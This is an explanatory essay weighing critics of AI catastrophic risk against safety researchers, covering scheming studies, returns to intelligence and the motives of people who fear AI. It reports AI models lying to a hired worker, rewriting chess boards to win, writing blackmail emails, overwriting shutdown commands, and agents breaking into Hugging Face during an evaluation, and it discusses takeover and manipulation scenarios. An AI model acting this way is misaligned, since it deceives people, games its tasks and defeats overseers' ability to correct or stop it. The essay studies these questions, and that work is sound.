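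In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warn against reading too much into studies of this kind. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words creatively. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeating that he wanted an orange.

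Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the research on whether AI schemes against people relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated language. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a test designed to keep out bots. People retelling the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although the model might just have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games.

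Summerfield and colleagues criticise the blackmail study because its designers closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The study therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work. They compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but has no wish to break anybody's legs at home. The comparison is a useful caution about judging what a model is like in general. It is less reassuring about a model with access to a real email account, since a threat sent while playing a part is still a threat. Anthropic also ran the test without threat or conflict, which is one of the controls that Summerfield and colleagues criticise other studies for lacking.

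Shutdown tests raise the same problem. In one, researchers told models to solve a series of maths problems but to allow themselves to be shut down partway through, and some models overwrote the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues note that a model given contradictory instructions is bound to ignore one of them some of the time, and that nobody would see a threat to humanity if it wavered between recommending two desserts. A reader of the techno-optimist newsletter Human Progress cited similar tests in which some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. Human Progress replied that the same models comply when the wording changes, which looks more like role-play than a stable drive to stay alive.

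That is a reasonable objection to anyone who thinks models have a survival instinct, but instrumental convergence doesn't predict one. Russell's robot resists being switched off only when that would stop it from fetching coffee, so its behaviour should also vary with circumstances. If models resist more when shutdown would do more damage to their task, that supports Russell. If a trivial change of wording reverses their behaviour while the task and the stakes stay the same, the newsletter's explanation is better.

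### Models that do what people ask

The best evidence for the critics comes from ordinary use of language models. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, points out that around 2015 many people expected that building a general AI that follows human values would be hard. Language models then turned out to be quite general and to understand those values well. Some safety researchers reply that they never doubted a machine would understand human values and always said the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett answers that the models also mostly carry out instructions as people intended. They can also explain what an off switch is, and what would happen if someone used it, without trying to stop anyone from using it.

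Thorstad makes a similar point with one of Russell's examples, a superintelligence that gives every human tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would do this. It refused, explaining that the purpose of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering. One answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with a laboratory, since the models in Anthropic's experiment wrote emails that did not match their usual behaviour. But the answer does show that a model can fill in conditions that nobody stated, which the coffee robot could not do. Pinker predicted this much when he said that understanding people's intentions was part of intelligence.

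Thorstad accepts that training can instil the wrong goal. One system, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Another, which earned points for the height of a red brick's bottom face, learned to turn the brick upside down instead of stacking it on a blue one. But these were simple systems in narrow settings, and he expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He adds that slight misalignment is not enough for a catastrophe. For example, a machine that gives slightly too much weight to whether people drink green tea has a goal its makers didn't want, but it threatens nobody.

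A critic of Barnett's answered that Bostrom had predicted good behaviour from weak systems. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described machines that become safer as they become cleverer, until one is powerful enough to turn on people. Barnett replied that this would explain the evidence only if today's models were pretending to be helpful as part of a plan to seize power, and he didn't believe they were. The critic agreed that they were not plotting, but pointed out that Bostrom had also described a machine that never pretends. It tries to make its sponsor happy, and does so by being useful until it realises that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

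Andreessen's complaint about untestable hypotheses would apply to an estimate of the danger that no amount of good behaviour could lower. Barnett argues only that people should now think alignment is easier than they did, not that it is solved. His critic accepted some of this, and said he had grown more hopeful about the technical problem because machines had acquired general knowledge before much ability to act on their own. He also worried about what would happen as that ability grew.

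Barnett predicted that over the next few years models would become much better at acting on their own while remaining about as willing to accept correction and shutdown. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. If METR is right, LeCun can fairly say that this was not a struggle for dominance. Russell can reply that an interest in a score was enough to lead to the break-in, without anyone building in a desire for dominance.

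## The claim that more intelligence brings little more power

A machine with a dangerous goal also needs the power to achieve it. Yarvin thinks that no machine could get enough power to threaten humanity, however intelligent it became. He made the case in 2021 in his newsletter, Gray Mirror, and returned to it in two posts the next year. His argument runs roughly:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find useful patterns in confusing data.
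2. The simplest patterns are the most useful, and people have already found most of them.
3. So a mind far cleverer than the cleverest people would have only a little more power than they do.
4. Machines also depend on electricity, hardware and physical experiments, which people control.
5. So there is no AI risk.

### The cat, the person and the superintelligence

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, reproduces Yarvin's best-known illustration, in which a cat has an IQ of 14, a person 140 and a superintelligence 14,000. The person understands addition much better than the cat, but "the superintelligence does not understand addition much better than you." The numbers are only illustrative, since IQ compares people with each other.

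Addition suits Yarvin's argument because people are already almost as good at it as possible. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that a task can leave little room to improve on human ability either because it is so easy that people do it nearly perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Many tasks lie between these extremes. People had played Go for more than two thousand years, for example, but AlphaGo still beat one of the best players in 2016.

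The cat is also an awkward example for Yarvin. He says that an IQ of 14 is already enough to find most of the easy patterns. But the patterns that cats missed include writing, vaccines and gunpowder, and people now decide whether a great many cats live or die. So a mind that has found most of the useful patterns can still be controlled by one that has found a few more.

Yarvin describes the power of intelligence as sigmoidal, or S-shaped. Each extra unit of intelligence adds more power than the one before until the middle of the curve, then less and less until the curve is almost flat. Diminishing returns alone would not make people safe, because a quantity can grow more and more slowly without ever levelling off. His argument also requires the cleverest people to be near the flat part. He thinks they are, but he has no measurement of the curve.

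Nintil agrees that returns to intelligence diminish, and gives a better reason. Being cleverer doesn't help to the extent that the world is like a fair coin toss, which nobody can call correctly more than half the time. Nintil argues that large social processes would probably be about as predictable to a superintelligence as to a very smart person with the right software.

### Yarvin's correction

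In Gray Mirror's *Do not punch rationalists*, Yarvin answered a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which a superintelligence emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins, and so builds microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Yarvin proposed keeping an AI harmless by letting it make only GET requests, which web browsers use to load pages. Browsers use other kinds of request to place orders or send messages, so he thought such an AI could read the internet but not act on it. He wrote that sending an email with a GET request was physically impossible.

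Readers pointed out that attackers had broken into real servers using only GET requests. In Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, Yarvin conceded that "you are right and I was wrong", though he said he had stated his case "just slightly too strongly". He kept his main claim, writing that some servers must be vulnerable to the right request but that an infinite intelligence would not be infinitely better at finding them. He argued that if it were possible to take over servers across the internet this way, somebody would already be trying.

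An attacker only needs to be better than the people defending the server, not infinitely better. The correction also matters more than Yarvin allows, because he is an experienced programmer who was wrong about what could get through a barrier he chose. In 2021 he had written that 99.9% of everything was "mathematically invulnerable to hacking". The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that machines can find a way into a technology company's systems, though it doesn't refute his percentage.

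One of the two examples added in the follow-up post is a system administrator whom a superintelligence tries to manipulate with a line of text. He will ignore anything that looks weird, and he gives less weight to a line in a log than to an email from his boss. His psychology therefore limits what the machine can make him do, however clever it is. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a message that hypnotises its reader. But an email with an ordinary request wouldn't look weird, and human fraudsters make a living from such emails. Nintil thinks bribery and normal persuasion would be enough.

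Yarvin takes the other example from the physicist Richard Feynman. Somebody asks a superintelligence how long the Emperor of China's nose is, though nobody has ever seen it. The machine might guess better than any human by studying DNA and portraits of his relatives, but the emperor's doctor would do better with a pair of calipers. That is true, but a machine that understood this would try to get the doctor's measurement, perhaps by paying him, so ignorance would limit its power only while people could keep it away from instruments and from everyone who uses them.

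### Experiments and off switches

Yarvin has a better argument about engineering. Scientists know the laws that govern water, he says, but cannot calculate its boiling point from them to within 10%, and rocket engineers still need test stands. He concludes that a superintelligence could not design a killer robot by reasoning alone and have the parts shipped from China as "hydroponic supplies". It would need somewhere to build robots and see how they fail. He doesn't consider AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, a counterexample, because he thinks it learned the tricks by which evolved proteins fold and would fail on any other kind.

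Nintil finds this reasonable but not airtight, and the self-driving car company Waymo illustrates both points. According to Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. The company still needed real roads, as Yarvin would expect, but it drove a thousand simulated miles for every real one. Understanding AI adds that simulation works well enough for a simple mechanical task, such as a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube, but becomes much harder as tasks become more complex.

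Even a few experiments take time, and that limits what a fast mind can gain. If people spend a fraction *q* of a project waiting for physical processes, and a machine does the rest *k* times as fast as they do, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*)/*k*)

Suppose a weapons programme would take people ten years, two of them spent waiting for tests. A machine that thought 100 times as fast would need about two years and one month, and an infinitely fast one would still need two years. These numbers are invented, but they show why Yarvin is right that a machine cannot avoid the wait for physical tests by thinking faster. People would have two years to notice the programme. If they didn't, they would face its weapons about eight years before they could have built their own.

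Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also accepts that returns to intelligence diminish. He expects slow experiments and other practical limits to hold AI back at first, but he expects it to find ways around many of them later, though not around the laws of physics. He still thinks AI is dangerous, so one can accept the first part of Yarvin's argument without accepting Yarvin's conclusion.

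People who expect AI to do seemingly impossible things also reply that a less intelligent being may not foresee what a more intelligent one can do. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives the example of a chimpanzee in a tree, which might feel safe from humans because it cannot imagine ladders, arrows or helicopters. The example is a fair reminder that unforeseen feats can be possible, but the same argument could be made for any feat, so it cannot show that a particular one is possible. Nintil also doubts that people are as ignorant as the chimp, because they already know the laws of physics fairly well.

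Yarvin's other argument from the physical world is that AIs are "natural slaves", a phrase he takes from Aristotle, because they run on hardware that somebody can switch off. *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?*, a LessWrong discussion, explains that on his view the virtual world depends on the physical one much more than the reverse. The participant who wrote this summary thought that would be true early on but less so once AI was part of the economy and government. Hospitals and banks already rely on software, and switching it off would hurt their patients and customers.

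The collar also doesn't protect people from whoever holds the code. Yarvin imagines a supervillain with an obedient superintelligence, and thinks no advice it gave could let him take over the world, since even a man as rich as Jeff Bezos cannot turn his money into political control. In a later version, the owner is a clever schoolboy who wants to be homecoming king and to run his school. Yarvin is right that popularity and office depend on much besides intelligence, but an army could take control of the school by force, without winning a vote. Nintil adds that a machine acting for itself would be faster, and easier to coordinate, than a villain passing its instructions to human followers.

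### Prediction in a chaotic world

Heninger and Johnson give the idea of a ceiling a firmer basis in chaos theory, the study of systems in which small errors grow exponentially. Weather is the usual example. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

Suppose a forecast error doubles every two days. An error that starts at ε<sub>0</sub> will be ε<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/2</sup> after *t* days. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit *L*, it lasts

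*t* = 2 × log<sub>2</sub>(*L*/ε<sub>0</sub>) days

A forecaster who measures today's weather a thousand times as accurately can therefore predict it about 20 days further ahead (2 × log<sub>2</sub>(1,000)). Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

| Improvement in the first measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1 million times | 40 |
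| 1 billion times | 60 |

The two-day figure is hypothetical, but any fixed doubling time produces the same pattern. The improvements also eventually reach a physical limit. Heninger (2023) calculates that in pinball the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. Greater intelligence can't prevent this, because quantum mechanics makes some uncertainty at the atomic scale unavoidable.

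Human brains may also be chaotic. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks sometimes behave chaotically. If the brain as a whole amplifies tiny differences in the same way, nobody could predict some of what a person will do, and precise long-term manipulation would be harder. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far the brain does this.

Heninger and Johnson claim much less than Yarvin. They think that many tasks leave ample room to outperform humans, and that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system without predicting what it will do next. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it can be fairly sure of its profit for the year. AI Impacts, the group they wrote for, also doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are perfectly predictable.

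*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* responds to arguments of this kind that if chaos made planning impossible, humans could not plan either. To avoid this conclusion, a critic has to say that humanity has already found nearly all the regularity there is, which would also rule out much further human progress. The paper adds that people can sometimes control what they cannot predict. A double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, moves chaotically, but a rapid vibration will hold it upright. In the discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter suggests that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. For example, a farmer who can't forecast rain can dig a well.

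### Advantage over rivals

Twenty extra days of forecast might also be decisive if only one side had them. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and Eisenhower used it to launch the Normandy landings. The Germans did not expect an invasion in such weather, and their commander Erwin Rommel had gone home for his wife's birthday.

A superintelligence's power over people would depend on how it compared with them, not with the imaginary upper limit Yarvin uses. Consider two traders who each make 10,000 independent bets at even odds. One is right 50% of the time and the other 51%. The second trader will finish ahead of the first about 92% of the time, even though a critic could say that returns to skill have almost vanished. In real markets, such an edge may work only on limited sums. Yarvin suggests that a superintelligent trader might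 earn 40% a year but only on a relatively small fund, which would make it rich but wouldn't give it control of the world.

Nintil argues that a machine could be dangerous even if Yarvin is right about almost everything. It assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that AI cannot keep improving itself, and that AI is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. The machine it describes can do any mental task a human can, but 100 times faster, with a perfect memory and better planning. Such a machine would get through a 40-hour working week in 24 minutes. Ten thousand copies would do the mental work of a million people, and would not need sleep. Apart from the better planning, none of this requires a mind cleverer than the cleverest person, so the argument depends little on the shape of Yarvin's curve.

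The stronger side does not always win. Critics of AI risk often cite the Australian soldiers who went to war against emus in 1932 and failed to defeat them. Nintil answers that in such cases the stronger side held back or had to worry about public opinion.

George Hotz, a programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, argued in a public debate with Yudkowsky in August 2023 that AI would improve gradually rather than overnight, and that the resulting systems would fight each other because they could not trust one another. Yudkowsky answered that very intelligent machines would find ways to make deals with each other that excluded people. Hotz's argument is more convincing for rival systems with different goals than for ten thousand copies of one system. Even if the machines did fight, the fighting could harm people living nearby.

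### Arguments from 2017

Some earlier critics made a different argument against the idea of superintelligence, that intelligence is not a single quantity. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and founding editor of *Wired*, responded to the question he heard most at his talks, whether AI would take everyone's jobs and resources and drive humanity extinct. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing, and that human minds are not general-purpose and AIs will not be either.

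One mind can be more capable than another even though, as Kelly rightly says, no single number can describe a mind. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, we can tell who is better without a single scale. A machine would not have to surpass people at everything to be dangerous. It could be hopeless at poetry but better than people at planning, persuasion and weapons design. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on Princeton's CITP Blog, calls his arguments unconvincing and says machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass ours eventually.

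In the same year François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". Nintil quotes his remark that "the intelligence of an octopus is specialized in the problem of being an octopus". Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if every string of ones and zeros is equally likely, any method for predicting the next digit will be right half the time. But strings in the real world are not equally likely. The Sun has risen every day so far, and a method that predicts it will rise tomorrow does better than one that doesn't. Nintil replies that the theorem has little force when the environment is the Earth and the problem is how to take it over.

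Chollet supported his view with the AI of the time, which could play Go or classify images but not do both. Single language models now write software, translate and discuss medicine, so that evidence is much weaker today. His doubts about an intelligence explosion have held up better. Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If a machine's first redesign raises its ability by 10 points and every later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points. If each redesign adds more than the last, the gains have no such limit. Chollet expected obstacles to accumulate, as they do in science, where progress has not sped up in proportion to the number of researchers. His argument concerns the speed of self-improvement, but Nintil's machine would be dangerous even if it never improved itself.

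### Power and the evidence of 2026

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the claim more carefully in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Hunter-gatherers had brains like ours but far less power, because they lacked our tools and accumulated knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can limit the danger by restricting what they let AI systems control. Unlike Yarvin, they also made testable predictions. They expected that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

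In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. This counts against Yarvin, who thought the most able people were already close to the top. It is less clear that it counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, since people who give to a charity may be glad they did, and persuading someone to hand over a laboratory would be different.

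Mathematics provides more evidence that there is room above human ability. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI warned that the unchecked results could contain errors. If most of the results hold up, people had left many patterns within reach undiscovered. But Yarvin's physical obstacles matter least in mathematics, because a proof requires no laboratory and no one's cooperation, so a machine could surpass every human mathematician and still be unable to get control of a factory.

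"Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a clearer weakness. The researchers gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This supports the view that technical skill is not enough, though there were only two cases. It doesn't show a ceiling on intelligence, because the human authors could do what the agents could not.

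Yarvin now finds AI more useful than his earlier posts suggest. In a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he compared its effects to those of the Industrial Revolution and expected it to destroy the livelihoods of translators, graphic designers and lawyers. He thought that progress might well level off, and said that he still had to guide Claude closely through work that was new to it. But problems that would once have taken him a week now took two hours, and he was close to stopping his company's programmers from writing code by hand. These remarks do not retract his claim that AI cannot take over the world, but the usefulness he describes does answer his 2022 question of why anyone would let a program they did not understand do more than read.

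## How the critics describe AI safety researchers

Many of the critics also make claims about the people who fear AI, variously describing safety researchers as slave-owners, cultists, profiteers and lunatics. These accusations don't fit together very well, because someone who spreads a fear he doesn't feel in order to profit from regulation is not a fanatic. A large movement may still contain some people of each kind.

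### Arguments and testimony

Someone who rejects a belief because of where it came from, without asking whether it is true, commits the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by a fire, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Benzene is a ring, however he came to the idea. Likewise, Bostrom's motives, whether fear or money, don't affect whether his argument is sound, because he sets out his premises and anyone can examine them.

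Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word for something. Suppose one car in ten at a garage has worn brakes. An honest mechanic reports worn brakes in 90% of the cars that have them and, by mistake, in 10% of the cars that don't. Out of 100 cars, he reports nine of the ten bad ones and nine of the 90 good ones, so a driver who is told her brakes are worn has a 50% chance of needing new ones. A crooked mechanic tells every driver that her brakes are worn, so his customer's chance is still 10%. She should ignore his report, but not conclude that her brakes are fine. If she can measure the brake pads herself, she doesn't need to know whether either mechanic is honest.

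In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Readers cannot work out that number themselves, so it is fair to ask what he might gain by exaggerating, and also what people who give such warnings lose. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the same week, warning that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. That makes it more likely that he believes what he says, though sincere people are often wrong.

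### Enslaving a superior mind

Land sees safety research as an attempt to enslave a mind better than our own, out of attachment to one species. He is partly right. Safety researchers openly want people to be able to correct AI systems and switch them off, mainly for the sake of human beings. But the word "enslave" also implies that the machine would have interests of its own, which its makers would be wrong to override. Andreessen could not agree, because he sees AI as a machine like a toaster, with no interests to override.

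One survey gives some evidence against Land's charge that safety researchers are chauvinists who care only about their own species. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) asked 111 people with a background in machine learning how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that some AIs might have a welfare that people should care about. Safety researchers agreed most, averaging 4.29, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. However, all the averages for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

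Someone can care about a prisoner's welfare and still keep him locked up, so Land could maintain the charge. If he were right, that would be a reason against controlling such machines, but they would be no less dangerous, since an unjustly held prisoner may still kill his guards.

### The charge that AI risk is a cult

In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen admits that impugning people's motives is not enough. He then makes an exception for those who fear extinction, because he finds their position unscientific and says it already involves calls for violence. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that March that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban.

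As evidence of a cult, Andreessen cites such proposals, rich donors including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and a resemblance to millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform the world and reward the faithful. He copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts references to AI in square brackets. To the part about believers being rewarded, he adds "or at least acknowledged to have been correct all along". With that addition, the definition also fits a geologist who predicts an eruption and wants a town evacuated. It nearly fits Andreessen too, since he expects AI to transform society and calls its development a moral obligation.

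A sociologist could test Andreessen's charge that the movement is a cult by asking whether it isolates its members, punishes dissent or makes it hard to leave. Some evidence supports him. In 2021, Taylor described secrecy and psychological pressure during her time at and around MIRI. But she published her account on LessWrong, where people connected with MIRI argued with her in public, which would be unusual in a cult.

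The charge is least convincing as an explanation of why people fear AI, because the fear extends well beyond any one community. In December 2024, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals to take its latest survey, and it released the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. It also gives the median researcher's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, which was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average, which was 18.3%.

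Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and worried people may have been more willing to take part. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its method. Whether or not the sample was biased, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question gave a chance of at least 10%. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, about 760 published AI researchers, or nearly 4% of those invited, took it seriously.

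Self-selection does produce much higher estimates elsewhere. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it started, compared with 16.2% among researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Andreessen would be right not to judge expert opinion by such an audience. In a separate study of more than 4,000 researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question.

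### A diagnosis

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over their own development. In one ending, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. The newsletter From the New World calls this "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality". Its writer adds "Goldwater rule be damned", a reference to American psychiatrists' rule against diagnosing public figures they have not examined.

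The writer offers no evidence about anyone's health, though a doctor could check such a claim by examining the people concerned. A diagnosis also wouldn't show whether the forecast is right. Georg Cantor spent long periods in mental hospitals, and mathematicians still use his theory of infinite sets. If taking the possibility of extinction seriously were itself a symptom, a large share of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey would have it.

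The writer also makes an argument, which deserves more attention than the insult. He says that every major field of research follows an S-shaped curve, eventually yielding fewer discoveries, and that the remaining problems in AI are becoming harder faster than researchers' tools improve. The second claim is testable and, if true, would undermine AI 2027. The S-shaped curve alone would not, because it includes a period of rapid progress before the slowdown. Railway building, for example, levelled off only after railways had crossed whole continents.

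### "Doomer" and "decel"

Writers in e/acc prefer the words "doomer" and "decel", short for decelerationist. The New Atlantis explains that they use "decel" for someone with a passive and overcautious attitude to the future. Both words are scornful, but they also make factual claims about a person, "doomer" that he expects disaster and "decel" that he wants to slow things down.

The second claim is true of many safety researchers. Most of those in Field's survey wanted people to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists "eventually, but not soon". When AI Impacts asked other researchers in 2024 what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

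Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, in which almost 40% wanted to slow down. These may be the same poll, if the first figure includes researchers who wanted to stop altogether and the second leaves them out.

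"Doomer" is less accurate, because few of the people called doomers are sure of doom. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In the Cybernews poll, about 64% of researchers thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but nearly half expected AI to be good in the long run.

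The New Atlantis, which is sympathetic to e/acc, suggests two less insulting motives. AI safety may appeal to people who find comfort in predicting human behaviour with mathematics, or it may reassure a technology industry short of money that it still matters. Surveys offer rough evidence against the second suggestion. If a slump caused the worry, it should have faded when investors poured money into AI in 2024, but the median estimate of the risk doubled between the 2023 survey and the next one.

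### What the sceptics have read

Safety researchers, in turn, say that the people who disagree with them have not read the relevant work. Field found some support for this. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Among academics, 70% had little or no familiarity with the term. People who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity.

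His evidence for that is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also randomly assigned participants one of several short texts, including an extract from Stuart Russell, and their opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a clear explanation of the argument should have had more effect, though a single extract may be too little to change anyone's mind.

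The survey also lends the critics some support, since the most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning. The table shows how much each group agreed with five statements, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
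| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

The groups were closest on whether machines will come to protect themselves, the claim Andreessen thinks absurd. They differed much more on whether people could switch the machines off. Opinions also did not divide neatly into two camps. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

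### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists had supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and that bootleggers had supported them because they could sell illegally while the shops were closed. Andreessen applies the idea to AI. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are people who expect to profit from regulation. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail. The biggest banks grew bigger after it passed.

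Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", as Confino (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*. The accusation is serious, because rules that only large companies can afford to follow sometimes protect those companies. Checking it would require naming a company, finding the rules it asked for and working out what they cost its rivals. When Fortune asked which companies Andreessen meant, a spokesperson for his firm, a16z, declined to give examples.

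Andreessen also counts salaried safety researchers as bootleggers, because they are "paid to be doomers". This stretches the comparison, because a bootlegger profits from the ban itself, whereas a researcher's salary depends on people continuing to worry, and a successful ban might put her out of work. Most experts earn money from the problem they study. Oncologists would earn less if there were no cancer, but their income is not evidence that tumours are harmless.

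Pay from an AI company is harder to interpret, because the company may want to seem both powerful and safe. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and admit that their sample is unrepresentative.

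More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The signers are too numerous to dismiss as a fringe, but the companies employ many thousands of people, so the letter doesn't show what most of them think. It is also weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation. Employees' shares may lose value if their company slows down alone, but if every company slows down together, the leaders may keep their lead, an arrangement Andreessen would call a cartel.

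His theory explains the academics less well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors. Some are from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which would be consistent with a cartel. But others are academics, including the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and computer scientists such as Andrew Barto and Sheila McIlraith, who would get no obvious benefit from rules that shut out start-ups.

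Andreessen has a better point about people who build AI while warning against it. He tells his readers to "watch their actions, not their words", and suspects that such people exaggerate the danger to make their work sound important. Some insiders partly agree. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies could stop without waiting for each other. Nanda answers that he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the danger. One could check whether Nanda's projects fit his explanation and judge a company's sincerity by what it gives up.

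### Clark and Sacks

The best-known accusation against a particular company followed a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark says that people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He says he is optimistic about the technology but also deeply afraid, and he urges the public to force companies to publish what they know about the risks.

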